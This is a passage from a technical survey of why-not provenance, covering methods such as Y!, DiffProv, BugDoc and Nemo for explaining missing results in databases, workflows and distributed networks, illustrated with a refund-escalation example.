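ten Cate, Civili and colleagues (2015), in *High-Level Why-Not Explanations Using Ontologies*, take the categories from an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate. They define an explanation as a combination of concepts that includes the missing row and no row of the actual result. If a shop in San Francisco is missing from a list of shops that stock a certain Bluetooth headset, the explanation might be that no San Francisco shop stocks any Bluetooth headsets. If no shop in California does either, that is a more general explanation, and the aim is to find one that nothing more general can replace. Deciding whether any explanation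 exists is NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, when the number of columns in the result has a limit and the ontology uses a suitable language.

This definition ignores how the query works. While the roster is empty, the network escalates nothing, so every concept that includes case 17 qualifies. The most general explanation would be that no refund case was escalated. That would usefully direct attention away from the details of case 17, but it wouldn't mention the roster or the score. Glavic and colleagues instead generalise the failed derivations, so their explanations still show which condition failed.

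### How hard it is to find a smallest repair

An investigator may only want to know what would have had to be different. Making one derivation succeed is enough to answer that. Comer and Tannen's *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* (2026) defines a repair as a set of facts to add or delete so that the missing row appears, and measures a repair's size by the number of facts in it.

The difficulty depends on what the query does and whether it is fixed in advance or is part of the input, along with the data. The escalation rule uses a join to match cases with supervisors, then projection, which leaves columns out of the result, to return only the case.

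| Query | Does any repair exist? | Finding a smallest repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the input, no recursion, each table used at most once per rule | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Part of the input, no recursion, projection and join both allowed | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Part of the input, with recursion | exponential time | at least exponential time in the worst case |
| Part of the input, any query in relational algebra | no algorithm can always decide | no algorithm can always succeed |
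| Fixed semi-positive Datalog program | polynomial time | polynomial time |

A semi-positive program may negate facts stored in the database but not facts that its own rules derive. Holding the program constant makes the problem easier because it limits the size of the smallest repair. For example, a rule with two positive conditions and one negated condition never needs more than two additions and one deletion, however large the database is. An algorithm can therefore try every repair up to that size.

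In the refund example, the company's escalation rules stay the same from one incident to the next and only the records change, so the last row of the table applies. But polynomial time can still be slow. If a smallest repair might involve five facts out of 1,000 candidates, there are more than 8 trillion sets of five to try.

An auditor who writes new queries for each investigation has less assurance of a fast answer. Long queries that join a table to itself many times can fall into the NP-hard case, where Comer and Tannen show that even a good approximation is hard to find. The auditor can usually learn quickly that a repair exists, but finding the smallest one may take too long. Recursion suits questions about whether a warning could have reached a supervisor through any chain of agents. A single recursive program chosen in advance stays in the polynomial case, but a tool that accepts arbitrary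 recursive programs could be very slow on some of them.

The result for semi-positive programs does not extend to rules about everything in a table, because these rules put no fixed limit on the size of a repair. Suppose a network reports "all clear" only when there are no open alarms. If the report is missing and there are 40 open alarms, the smallest repair deletes all 40.

Even a quick answer may not be the one an investigator needs. Comer and Tannen's language has no ≥ operator, so to express the refund rules in it we would replace the threshold with a table of scores that count as high. There are then at least two smallest repairs. Both put somebody on duty, but one also gives case 17 a higher score, while the other adds 0.74 to the table. Each repair adds two facts, so comparing their sizes does not settle whether the company should question the score or the threshold.

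### Support in current software

PUG can answer why-not questions and its code is public, but it is a research system. ProvSQL, an extension that adds provenance to the widely used PostgreSQL database, explains why a row is in a result but not why one is absent. ProvSQL's *Feature-gap analysis*, a planning document, lists why-not provenance as a missing feature with high demand and complexity. It proposes computing only the part of an explanation relevant to the question, or a sampled summary, because the complete set of failed derivations would be too large to store.

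The document also lists a feature that would relax the closed-world assumption, under which ProvSQL currently gives any fact missing from the database a probability of zero. The feature would let that probability be anything from zero to a chosen limit, so query results would have a range of probabilities. An investigator could then allow for the possibility that a supervisor was left off the roster by mistake.

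## What if the steps of a workflow are black boxes?

The explanations so far rely on knowing what each step does. A database filter treats every row separately, so if case 17 enters the score filter and doesn't come out, the reason must be its own score and the threshold. A workflow may instead chain programs from different sources and record only what each one read and wrote. Each of these steps is a black box, meaning a module whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not.

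Suppose the company replaces the score filter with a fraud program bought from another firm. Each night the program reads a file of 200 refund cases and writes a file of the four it flagged. Case 17 is in the first file but not the second, so the company can tell that this step lost it, but not why. The program may have rated case 17 as safe, it may flag only the four riskiest cases each night, or it may have crashed before reaching case 17. If it flags only the top four, case 17's absence depends partly on the other 199 cases, which a method that follows case 17 alone would never examine.

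Even identifying the step requires being able to recognise the case in both the step's input and its output. The query-based methods that Diestelkämper and colleagues review all depend on tracing a row's successors. If the fraud program gave its output new reference numbers, nobody could tell whether case 17 had a successor. *On Irregularity Localization for Scientific Data Analysis Workflows* (Vu, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2023) raises the same objection to provenance tools for debugging. These tools have to follow and label rows through the whole process, but scientific workflows consist mostly of black boxes.

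### Which outputs depend on which inputs

*UP & DOWN* (Dey, Belhajjame and colleagues, 2014) shows how much information is missing even for a module with two inputs and two outputs. The record contains all four values but does not show whether each output came from the first input, the second, both or neither. Each of the four input-output pairs may or may not be a real dependency, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible dependency patterns. A module with *n* inputs and *m* outputs has 2^(mn) possible patterns.

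The possibilities multiply across a workflow. Their example has four modules that process readings from a climate sensor:

| Module | Inputs | Outputs | Possible patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the sensor | 1 | 5 | 32 |
| Interpret its status flags | 3 | 2 | 64 |
| Convert the temperature to kelvin | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Calculate a range | 2 | 1 | 4 |

When a step is a black box, workflow provenance typically assumes that every output depends on every input, according to Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues (2012). This assumption misses no real dependencies, but it includes many false ones. If a sensor is faulty, a laboratory might throw away results that the sensor never affected. When a result is missing, the same assumption makes every input to every earlier step a possible cause.

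Dey and colleagues narrow the possibilities using three kinds of evidence:

- The workflow's designer may know that a particular output needs certain inputs.
- The records of past runs may link one value to another from which it was derived.
- If changing one input while keeping the others fixed changes an output, the output depends on that input.

Their program generates the possible patterns and discards any that contradict this evidence. In the climate example, it cut 32,768 patterns to six. All the remaining uncertainty was in the module that interprets the flags.

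That is a large reduction, but changing an input can show only that a program uses it, not that the program ignores it. If someone raises the score of case 17 from 0.74 to 0.78 and the fraud program still doesn't flag it, the program may ignore the score, or it may have a threshold of 0.8. Even the correct pattern would show only that the flag depends on the score, not what score would have produced a flag. In the database version, the filter contained that number.

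Dey and colleagues also assume that dependencies stay the same from run to run, but acknowledge that this is not always true. A conditional module, for example, may use one of two inputs depending on the value of a third. Amsterdamer and colleagues point out that a module can also have an internal state that changes between runs, and that the usual provenance models leave out this state. For example, a fraud program that flags a customer's third refund in a month would treat two identical requests differently.

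Their own solution is to expose what the modules do by using Pig Latin, a data-processing language, so that the provenance can include internal state and finer dependencies. This won't help a company whose supplier keeps its code secret. *PROBER* (2010), which deals with information-extraction pipelines, treats the steps as black boxes and defines provenance through minimal subsets of a step's inputs, partly to limit how many records a person has to check.

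### Blaming a module for an absence

Research on why-not questions for workflows is sparse. Chapman and Jagadish's algorithm covered them in 2009, and Belhajjame, a co-author of *UP & DOWN*, returned to them in a four-page paper, *On Answering Why-Not Queries Against Scientific Workflow Provenance* (2018). Yet *Towards dimensions and granularity in a unified workflow and data provenance framework* (2025) says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet stated the why-not question for workflow provenance. It suggests answering the question with notes, design comments and warnings collected while people plan and run an experiment. If somebody had written a comment that the fraud program skips customers of more than ten years, it could explain an absence that no trace of inputs and outputs would.

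To blame a black-box module, an investigator has to show that a usable input reached it and that no corresponding output left it. It can be hard to tell whether an input was usable, because that depends on the module's hidden code. Suppose an earlier program wrote the amount of case 17 as "12.000", using the point as a thousands separator, and the fraud program read it as twelve. The case disappeared at the fraud program, but changing the earlier program would be an equally good repair, so an investigator can't choose between the two repairs just from a record of which step lost the case.

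### Comparing two runs

Another approach is to compare the run with a second one that turned out differently. *Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis* (Missier, Woodman and colleagues, 2014) applied this to reproducing scientific results. *Why-Diff* (Thavasimani, Cala and Missier, 2017) introduced a simple algorithm that goes through the metadata of two runs in lock-step. Cause analysis uses it to look for the reason behind an unexpected difference in results, while impact analysis uses it to follow the effects of a change the experimenter made on purpose. The paper illustrates both with two workflows for analysing human genomic data.

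A later paper, also called *Why-Diff*, by Thavasimani, Cala and Missier (2019), covers workflows that differ in structure or in their individual components. The algorithm compares two provenance graphs and produces a third, called a delta graph, which can be turned into human-readable explanations. Thavasimani et al. tested it on both synthetic and real workflows.

If the network escalated case 16 the night before, the company could compare case 17 with it. At the escalation step, the two runs differ in both the flag and the roster, so the company would find both failed conditions. The comparison is less useful at the fraud program, because the two cases have different amounts, scores and customers, any of which might explain why only one case got a flag. If the program had received identical inputs on both nights and returned different outputs, the investigator could at least conclude that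 something missing from the record caused the difference, such as a new version of the program, a change in its internal state or chance.

*BugDoc* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) similarly says that the differences found by earlier work comparing good and bad runs often contain the root cause but don't necessarily identify it.

Comparing two runs can also be slow. Davidson, Eyal, Khanna and their co-authors (2009) report that finding the differences between two runs of the same workflow is NP-hard in general. They give polynomial-time algorithms for workflows built from steps in sequence and in parallel, with properly nested forks and loops. They found that this form could describe real scientific and business workflows, but a network in which any agent can message any other at any time may not have it.

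### Testing the inputs

Finding out which difference mattered takes new runs. BugDoc, the system that Lourenço and colleagues built, treats a whole pipeline as a black box with adjustable parameters, which can include its input data and the versions of its programs. Its simplest algorithm, Shortcut, works as follows:

1. Take a failed run and a successful run that differ in every parameter.
2. Change one parameter of the failed run to its value in the successful run, and run the pipeline again.
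3. If the pipeline still fails, keep the new value. If it succeeds, restore the old one.
4. Repeat for each parameter. The values left over from the original failed run are the suspected cause.
5. Check that no earlier successful run contained the same values.

Their example is a machine-learning pipeline that succeeds if its score is at least 0.6. The failed run used a dataset called Iris, and the successful run used one called Digits:

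| Dataset | Estimator | Library version | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 | failure |
| Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 | failure |
| Digits | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.3 | failure |
| Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 | success |

Only the library version is left from the failed run, so version 2.0 is the suspected cause. The number of runs Shortcut needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which matters when runs are slow. In one test, on a pipeline for training image-generating models, each run took about ten hours, and the pipeline had six parameters with up to five values each. Trying all 15,625 combinations one after another would take nearly 18 years, whereas Shortcut needs about six runs.

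One weakness of Shortcut is that its answer can depend on the order of its tests, much as Chapman and Jagadish's answer depended on the order of the operators. Suppose a run counts as failed if the network doesn't escalate, and the successful run is a request for 15,000 with a score of 0.9 and Ana on duty. Changing the amount in case 17 to 15,000 doesn't produce an escalation. Neither does changing the score to 0.9, because nobody is on duty, so Shortcut keeps the new score and rules out the old one as a cause. Adding Ana then produces an escalation, and Shortcut returns the empty roster as the cause. If it had tested the roster before the score, it would have returned the score.

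Lourenço and colleagues say their root causes are not counterfactuals. A root cause in their sense always leads to failure, but removing it does not guarantee success, because another cause may still make the run fail. They also provide a version of Shortcut that repeats the procedure with several successful runs and combines the answers. That wouldn't help with case 17 unless the order of the tests changed too, since every successful run has both a high score and somebody on duty. Their third algorithm builds decision trees from the runs and tests the combinations that always seem to fail. It can find several causes, including inequalities such as a score below 0.8, but in the worst case the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

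In tests on synthetic pipelines with 3 to 15 parameters, BugDoc balanced precision and recall better than two earlier methods, Data X-Ray and Explanation Tables, given the same number of runs. It also found all the known causes of failure in three real-world cases. But the researchers compiled the list of known causes by manually checking causes that had been identified, so the list could omit any cause that every method missed.

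### Why shrinking the input does not explain an absence

Vu and colleagues also rerun black-box workflows, but they remove rows of data instead of changing parameters. One of their workflows counted shark attacks by time of day and reported a suspicious 166 at seven in the morning. Their method repeatedly removes part of the input and checks whether the suspicious count remains. It reduced 25,614 rows to 166, of which only 21 gave the time as "07h00". The others had "Morning" or "Evening", and a data-cleaning step had converted both to seven o'clock.

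Removing one row at a time took 25,780 runs and about 74 minutes. Vu and colleagues' strategy, which groups similar rows, reached the same result with 387 runs in about half a minute. This works well for finding out why a strange result is present, but they say they do not address why a result is missing.

The method would not work on case 17, because removing data from the refund network never produces an escalation. The smallest input that still produces no escalation is an empty one. Answering a why-not question requires adding or changing something, and there is no natural limit to what an investigator could add. BugDoc tries only values from earlier runs, unless the user supplies others. If no supervisor has ever been on duty at night, no earlier run contains that value.

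### When the black box is a language model

In the second version of the refund example, a language model decides whether to flag a case, while the escalation rule remains in writing. Suppose the network saves everything the model received, including the risk score and the customer's message, along with everything it returned. Without any further runs, an investigator can get this far:

| Question about case 17 | Answer from the record |
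| --- | --- |
| Did the case reach the model? | Yes |
| Did the model flag it? | No |
| Would a flag alone have led to escalation? | No, because nobody was on duty |
| Would a person on duty alone have led to escalation? | No, because there was no flag |
| Did the risk score affect the model's decision? | Unknown |
| Would a score of 0.85 have produced a flag? | Unknown |
| Would a differently worded message have produced a flag? | Unknown |

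The fourth answer assumes that the model did not see the roster. If the model did see the roster, it might have flagged the case had somebody been there to receive it.

The three unknowns all concern what the model would have done with a different input, so resolving them means running the model again. One changed answer would not be enough, because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. A flag that appears after someone raises the score to 0.85 might have appeared anyway. BugDoc's definitions assume that the same inputs always give the same result, and Lourenço and colleagues offer no guarantee for intermittent failures. The investigator would therefore have to run both the original and the changed case many times and compare how often each gets a flag. If the model carries notes from earlier cases, or the supplier has updated it since, the new runs may not test the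 same system.

The customer's message is harder to test than the score. An investigator could replace it with the message from case 16, but a resulting flag would show only that the message mattered, not which part.

The company could make the black box smaller by having the model return a risk score and using a written rule to compare it with 0.8. If the model returned 0.7 for case 17, the investigator could trace the missing flag to that score and see how far it was below 0.8, but would still not know why the model returned it.

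## How is a missing event traced across many machines?

The methods described so far examine a single record, such as a database or the log of one workflow. In a network, every machine has its own record, and one machine may fail to act because a message from another never arrived. These records keep changing, so whether something is absent depends on where and when one looks. Wu and colleagues designed Y! to answer why-not questions about events in such distributed systems. They call its answers negative provenance, a form of why-not provenance that ties each absence to a machine and a time interval.

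### A web server that stops receiving requests

Their main example is a network with three switches in a row, which carry packets of data from the Internet to a web server and a DNS server, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. A central program, the controller, manages the switches by sending them flow entries, which are instructions for where to send each kind of packet. If a packet matches none of a switch's entries, the switch forwards it to the controller, which responds with a new entry.

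The controller can send the middle switch a general, low-priority entry for DNS requests and a specific, high-priority entry for web requests. When the switch has both, it sends all traffic to the right place. But the general entry also matches web requests. If the switch receives that entry first, it stops sending web requests to the controller, so the controller never issues the specific entry and the web server stops receiving requests. This might happen only when both entries expire during a lull in traffic, which would make the fault hard to reproduce.

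Ordinary provenance doesn't help here. As long as web requests arrive, their provenance contains only the correct entry, and once they stop there is no packet to trace. The operator could instead compare the state of the network before and after the requests stopped. Wu and colleagues object that a typical system changes so much that most of the differences would have nothing to do with the problem. If a chain of events caused the problem, the comparison would also find only the last event.

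### A negative twin for each event

Y! describes a network in Network Datalog, a version of Datalog in which every tuple has a location. Suppose the refund company runs its risk agent on a machine called Risk and its escalation agent on another called Desk:

```
flagged(@Risk, c)  :- risk(@Risk, c, s), s ≥ 0.8
flagged(@Desk, c)  :- flagged(@Risk, c)
escalate(@Desk, c) :- large(@Desk, c), flagged(@Desk, c), on_duty(@Desk, h)
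```

The @ sign marks the machine that holds the tuple. The second rule copies each flag from Risk to Desk, which requires sending a message.

Y! has ten types of event, and each has a negative twin:

| Event | Negative twin |
| --- | --- |
| A tuple exists on a machine for some period | The tuple never existed there during an interval |
| Somebody inserts or deletes a base tuple | Nobody did so during an interval |
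| A derived tuple gains or loses the support of a rule | It never did so during an interval |
| A tuple appears or disappears | It never did so during an interval |
| A machine sends or receives a message | It never did so during an interval |
| A message takes a certain time to arrive | The message left but did not arrive within an interval |

A single timestamp is enough to describe a flag's appearance, but describing its absence takes an interval, because the flag is missing at every moment until it appears. Someone asking why the flag is missing can choose any interval in which they noticed the absence, even if it doesn't cover the whole absence or include the moment when the cause occurred.

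### Building the explanation on demand

The complete graph of absences is usually infinite, because it would need a node for every tuple that could exist on each machine and for every shorter interval within each interval of absence. Y! therefore builds only the part that answers the question. It finds the immediate causes of an event, then the causes of those, until it reaches causes it can't explain further.

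Suppose an investigator asks why Desk had no flag for case 17 between 9:00 and 10:00. Y! would proceed as follows:

1. It checks whether Desk had the flag earlier and lost it. If so, the explanation includes the moment the flag disappeared and the fact that it never came back. Otherwise, the flag never appeared at all.
2. It works out how the flag could have appeared. Somebody has to insert a base tuple, a rule has to derive a local one, and a remote one has to arrive in a message. Desk's flags are remote.
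3. It lists the machines that could have sent the message. Here there is only Risk.
4. It searches Risk's log for the message, starting a little before 9:00 to allow for time in transit. Y! assumes a maximum delay, after which the recipient would no longer accept a message. If this is five seconds, the search covers 8:59:55 to 10:00.
5. If Risk sent nothing, Y! asks why Risk had no flag to send, and finds that no score of 0.8 or more existed there for case 17.

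If Risk had sent a flag at 9:40 that never arrived, the explanation at step 5 would have three parts: Risk sent no flag before 9:40, the flag it sent at 9:40 was lost, and it sent no other afterwards. Desk's log would look the same whether the flag was lost or never sent, but the two faults need different repairs, and telling them apart requires the logs of both machines. Without a maximum message delay, Y! would also have to search Risk's log back to the beginning, since a message sent at any time might still have been in transit.

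The size of an explanation depends heavily on the list of possible senders. The simplest list contains every machine with a rule that could produce the missing message, and the explanation must then show why each one did not send it. Knowing how the machines are connected can shorten the list. In routing, for example, messages come only from direct neighbours. Wu and colleagues suggest that the content of the missing message could rule out more machines, but they did not pursue this. The list includes machines that could have sent the message, whether or not they should have.

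### Choosing among reasons

When there are several sufficient reasons for an absence, Y! looks a few levels ahead to estimate which will take the fewest steps to explain. Because it selects for short explanations and every message between machines adds steps, it tends to favour causes close to the absence over causes on distant machines. Spreading the refund network over two machines therefore lengthens the explanation of the missing flag but not the explanation of the empty roster.

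Sometimes no single condition explains the whole absence. Suppose the company changes its rule so that a case can go only to somebody who is on duty and has authority over refunds. Of its 300 employees, 200 are off duty, and the other 100 are on duty but have no authority. The explanation then has to divide the employees between the two conditions. If some employees fail both, there are many ways to divide them, and finding the one that gives the smallest explanation is NP-hard in general. Y! starts with the condition that covers the largest group. If two groups are the same size, it explores both for a few steps and keeps the simpler one.

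### What the explanation guarantees

Wu and colleagues define three properties of a good explanation and prove, in the longer version of their paper, that theirs has all of them:

- Soundness: everything in the explanation agrees with what happened. For example, it can't explain a missing flag by citing a message that nobody sent.
- Completeness: the explanation is enough to account for the absence. No possible run with the same external inputs would contain the missing event.
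- Minimality: no simpler explanation is also sound and complete, although there may be others that are equally minimal.

These guarantees hold only if the log accurately records the run and the rules accurately describe the machines. If Risk sent a flag that its log doesn't show, Y! will report that Risk sent nothing. A minimal explanation also need not list everything that was wrong. For case 17, an explanation that cites only the empty roster satisfies all three properties.

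### The explanation for the web server

In their test of the web server example, Wu and colleagues asked why the server had received no web requests between 15 and 185 seconds after the start. Y! gave this chain of reasons:

1. No requests arrived because the middle switch had no flow entry that would send them to the web server.
2. The controller would have issued such an entry only in response to a web request. Web requests reached the first switch at 81, 82 and 83 seconds.
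3. The middle switch already had an entry that matched them and sent them out through a different port, so they did not prompt the controller to issue the right one.
4. That entry came from a general policy, which the controller had adopted after a DNS request at 62 seconds.

The explanation starts with a missing event and ends with an event that occurred. After step 3, Y! only has to trace how an existing entry came about, which ordinary provenance can do. An operator who looked only at web traffic would probably have missed the DNS request.

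The raw explanation was much longer than this. Y! shortens its answers by cutting branches that contradict themselves or that the programmer has declared impossible, and by merging duplicates. It then combines common sequences into single nodes. For example, a message that fails to travel across five switches becomes one node, which the user can expand.

### A route lost because of a new link

Another test used BGP, the protocol by which the networks that make up the Internet exchange routes. Network 2 could reach network 7 by a path through networks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. It lost this route when somebody added a link between networks 8 and 9, neither of which was on the path.

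According to Y!, network 2 had no route because its provider, network 1, had stopped advertising one. Network 1 had stopped because it lost the route it received from network 3. The new link had given network 3 a shorter path to network 7 through network 8, so it switched at 37 seconds. Its old route ran through a customer, while the new one ran through a peer, a network with which it exchanges traffic as an equal. Under the usual commercial rules, network 3 could offer network 1 only routes through its own customers, so it stopped advertising one. The route at network 2 expired two seconds later.

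As in case 17, every participant followed its rules, but the expected result did not appear. The cause was several networks away from the symptom, so the operator of network 2 could have checked all its own settings without finding anything wrong.

### Tests and costs

Wu and colleagues tested Y! with nine queries in small simulated networks. Seven queries were about absences and two were about events that had occurred. Five of the nine involved networks with three switches and four hosts. The other four involved BGP networks with 4 to 18 routers, which recreated real failures from their survey of mailing lists. Y! gave the correct answer in all four BGP scenarios.

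Before simplification, the explanations contained 55 to 386 nodes. Cutting unhelpful branches removed about half of them, and combining sequences left 4 to 24. Wu and colleagues call the results readable, which seems fair for a graph of 24 nodes, but they measured the graph's size, not whether it helped operators find faults faster. The slowest query took 0.33 seconds.

Recording the necessary information slowed the controller down. The cost depended on how the researchers added Y!:

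| Version of the controller | Increase in response time | Decrease in throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General prototype, which works with any program in Network Datalog | 29% (95th percentile) | 14% |
| Hand-modified program for a faster controller | 1.6% (average) | 8.9% |

The storage Y! needs depends mainly on the amount of traffic. It keeps only the header and time of each packet, which takes 120 bytes. Each change to a flow entry takes about 450 bytes. Wu and colleagues estimate that a one-terabyte disk could easily hold 36 hours of records for 400 switches that each handle 45 packets a second. But if each switch handled a gigabit of traffic a second, Y! would produce about 30 gigabytes of records every second and fill the disk in just over half a minute. Searching such records could take minutes.

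In Wu and colleagues' simulations of up to 55 switches, Y! still answered queries in less than a second. In a separate test with 15 switches, moving the client further from the server increased the raw explanation from 250 nodes to 386, but the simplified explanation always had 16. These results are encouraging, but the networks were small and regular, and Y! was not tested in a large-scale deployment. Much of the simplification also comes from collapsing repetitive chains, and a network of agents that each do something different might have fewer of them.

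### Where the answers stop

Missing records limit what Y! can explain. If part of a network doesn't use Y!, an explanation ends at the first event outside the covered part. When Y! deletes old records to save space, it marks any node that depends on the deleted period as potentially incomplete, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a deleted record for something that never happened. This is a sensible exception to the closed-world assumption, but it works only for gaps that Y! has a record of.

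Y! could trace a fault to a wrong setting but not to the person who changed it, unless the records included that information. Y! also has no information about what a program was supposed to do, so the operator still has to recognise a bug.

In *Data Provenance at Internet Scale*, Chen, Wu and colleagues list further problems that were still open. One is how to investigate a fault across several organisations without exposing their private data. Another is how to explain delays. Y! can report that a flag left Risk and failed to reach Desk in time, but this kind of provenance doesn't explain why the message was slow.

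Y! also needs rules that describe how the system behaves. To get them for controllers written in Pyretic, Wu and colleagues automatically translated part of that language into Network Datalog. For BGP, they wrote their own description of how routers choose routes and replayed recorded messages through it. Neither approach would work for a language model that decides which refunds to flag, so Y! could trace a missing flag back to the model but no further.

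### Using a successful event as a reference

Even a correct explanation can bury the cause among irrelevant details. *The Good, the Bad, and the Differences* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Bob, who wants to know why his bus arrived five minutes late. A full provenance would list the arrival and departure times at every stop. If Bob instead asks why the bus was late today but not yesterday, the answer can leave out what the two journeys had in common and include only a traffic jam at stop G.

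Differential provenance compares a bad event with a similar one that turned out well. In the main example, web requests from certain untrusted addresses should go to a server next to a device that inspects traffic. The operator meant to cover addresses beginning with 4.3.2 and 4.3.3, but the flow entry covers only the first group. A request from 4.3.2.1 therefore reaches the right server, while one from 4.3.3.1 goes to another server.

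Simply subtracting one explanation from the other doesn't isolate the mistake, because the two requests took different paths after the faulty entry and almost everything that followed differed. The explanations had 156 and 201 nodes, and their difference had 278, although there was only one mistake.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, DiffProv, avoids this by replaying events:

1. It finds the external event that set off each chain, in this case the two requests. If these are of different types, such as a request and a change of settings, the comparison fails.
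2. It works out which differences to expect. The two requests have different addresses, for example, so anything computed from the addresses may differ as well.
3. It follows both chains forward to the first point where they differ in some other way.
4. It finds out what the bad chain lacks there, using the good chain as a guide to how the missing tuple could have come about.
5. It makes the necessary change in a copy of the system, lets events unfold again, and repeats the process until the two chains match.

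The changes DiffProv made along the way are its estimate of the root cause. Because the good chain shows how each missing tuple arose, DiffProv doesn't have to try combinations of changes, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the good chain. But it may miss a smaller repair because it tries only the route the good chain took.

For case 17, the good event could be the escalation of case 16, with a score of 0.9 and Ana on duty, and the bad event the automatic payment of case 17. DiffProv would put Ana on the roster and change case 17's score to 0.9. The operator can declare some facts unchangeable, and could reasonably do so for risk scores. DiffProv would then fail, but it would identify the score as the reason. It could propose a lower threshold only if the company stored the threshold as a setting rather than in the rule itself.

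### How well the comparison works

Chen and colleagues tested DiffProv on software-defined networks and on MapReduce, a method of processing large datasets on many machines. These are four of the scenarios, with sizes in nodes:

| Fault | Good explanation | Bad explanation | Plain difference | DiffProv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow entry that covers too few addresses | 156 | 201 | 278 | 1 |
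| Flow entry that has expired | 156 | 201 | 74 | 1 |
| Changed number of MapReduce workers | 588 | 588 | 240 | 1 |
| New program that drops the first word of each line | 588 | 438 | 216 | 1 |

In the last scenario, DiffProv could not see inside the program, but it identified the new version as the cause. A company could use the same approach to learn that refunds stopped being flagged when its supplier updated a language model, but it would not learn what the update had changed.

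In a harder test, Chen and colleagues recreated Stanford University's campus network, with 16 routers and 757,000 forwarding entries. Packets for one group of addresses disappeared on the way. Even with 20 unrelated faults and heavy background traffic added, DiffProv found the forwarding entry responsible. It could ignore the other faults because they had not affected the missing packets.

DiffProv usually found an answer in less than a minute, but replaying events can be slow. It took about 17 minutes for each of two faults in MapReduce jobs that processed 12.8 gigabytes of Wikipedia text. Comparisons based on replays may also be unreliable in a network of language models, because DiffProv assumes that events unfold in largely the same way each time.

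DiffProv depends even more on having a suitable reference. Chen and colleagues looked at 64 network problems posted to the Outages mailing list over four months in 2014. In 45 of them, the post mentioned something similar that had worked. In ten of those, the working example belonged to another organisation, so the operator might not have had access to its records, which leaves 35 problems, or slightly more than half. When the researchers chose ten unsuitable references at random, DiffProv failed every time with an error message that indicated the problem, instead of returning a wrong answer.

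A reference event can mislead even if it looks suitable, because DiffProv finds a change that would make the network treat the two events alike, whether or not it should. If case 16 went to a person only because of an error, the change DiffProv finds would repeat that error for case 17. If the network has never escalated a case, there is no good event to use as a reference.

### When the program lacks a step

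Differential provenance works best when someone made an identifiable mistake, such as putting a wrong address in a flow entry. *Fixed It For You* (Oldenburg, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) calls this an error of commission. In an error of omission, the programmer left something out, so there is no faulty line to find. This meaning of omission is narrower than the earlier one because the gap is in the program's design, and the machines may carry out every instruction they have.

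One example is a system that keeps copies of data on several machines. A client sends data to the primary machine. To make the system faster, the programmer had the primary acknowledge the data at once and copy it to the backup machines afterwards. If the primary crashes before making the copies, the data is lost, even though the client has received an acknowledgement.

Comparing a failed run with a successful one would show that the copying messages did not arrive. Resending them would make the failure less likely but would not rule it out, because every retry could be lost too. The comparison would not reveal the real problem, the acknowledgement, because it looks the same in both runs.

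Oldenburg and colleagues' debugger, Nemo, therefore also uses a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system should guarantee. It has the form "if A, then C":

- A: the client has an acknowledgement for its data.
- C: a working machine other than the primary has stored the data.

In the failed run, A held but C did not. Nemo finds the events that led to C in a successful run and proposes making them conditions for A as well. The primary would then have to wait for confirmation from the backups before the client could treat its data as safe. The repair prevents A from happening too early rather than making C more likely. It changed four lines of code, and an automatic search for failures found no further violations.

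The refund network could have the same flaw. Suppose it pays each refund immediately while the risk agent checks the case in the background, but the company's specification requires every refund to pass a check before it is paid. If the check is slow, the network pays before any flag can arrive. To fix this, the network should wait for a message that the check is complete, rather than pay whenever no flag has arrived. Resending the case to the risk agent wouldn't solve the problem.

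### How many bugs Nemo could repair

To estimate how often this would work, Oldenburg and colleagues classified 52 bugs from a published collection of faults in large distributed systems:

| Type of bug | Number | Help from Nemo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing, such as two messages arriving in the wrong order | 24 | Could propose a repair |
| Wrong response to an event, or wrong configuration | 12 | Could point to the likely location |
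| Other errors of concept or implementation | 11 | Depends on the bug |
| Wrong action after an error | 5 | None |

One of the timing bugs came from Cassandra, a distributed database. A message creating a new section of the database could arrive before or after a message with data for that section, and a machine that received the data first would discard it. Nemo's proposed fix changed one line so that the machine had to process the creation message first.

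Of the 52 bugs, Nemo could in principle repair only the 24 timing bugs. The researchers implemented only six protocols, three with timing bugs and three with logic bugs, and repaired the three timing bugs. They had excluded bugs that would have been hard to reproduce with their tools, so we can't infer from these 52 what share of all such bugs Nemo could repair.

Oldenburg and colleagues also deliberately gave Nemo ideal conditions to explore the limits of the approach. A central simulator ran every machine, recorded the provenance of every tuple and had a specification that a computer could read. Real companies rarely have all of this. The refund company may find the specification hardest to provide, because "a person should see every suspicious refund" is not precise enough until somebody defines "suspicious".

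*Seeing the forest and the trees* (Ramasubramanian, 2022) compares runs under conditions closer to ordinary operation. It describes an incident in which engineers took nearly three hours to restore a service and spent two and a half of them working out what to do. Ramasubramanian argues that comparing one failed run with one successful run can cause false alarms, because successful runs may take many different paths. The paper's method, ACT, therefore compares many successful and failed runs. In tests on data from eBay and two other systems, with failures simulated by altering the records of real requests, ACT gave exactly the expected answer in all but a few cases. Two methods that compare pairs of runs gave wrong answers in 30–50% of the simulations.

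### Repairing the program automatically

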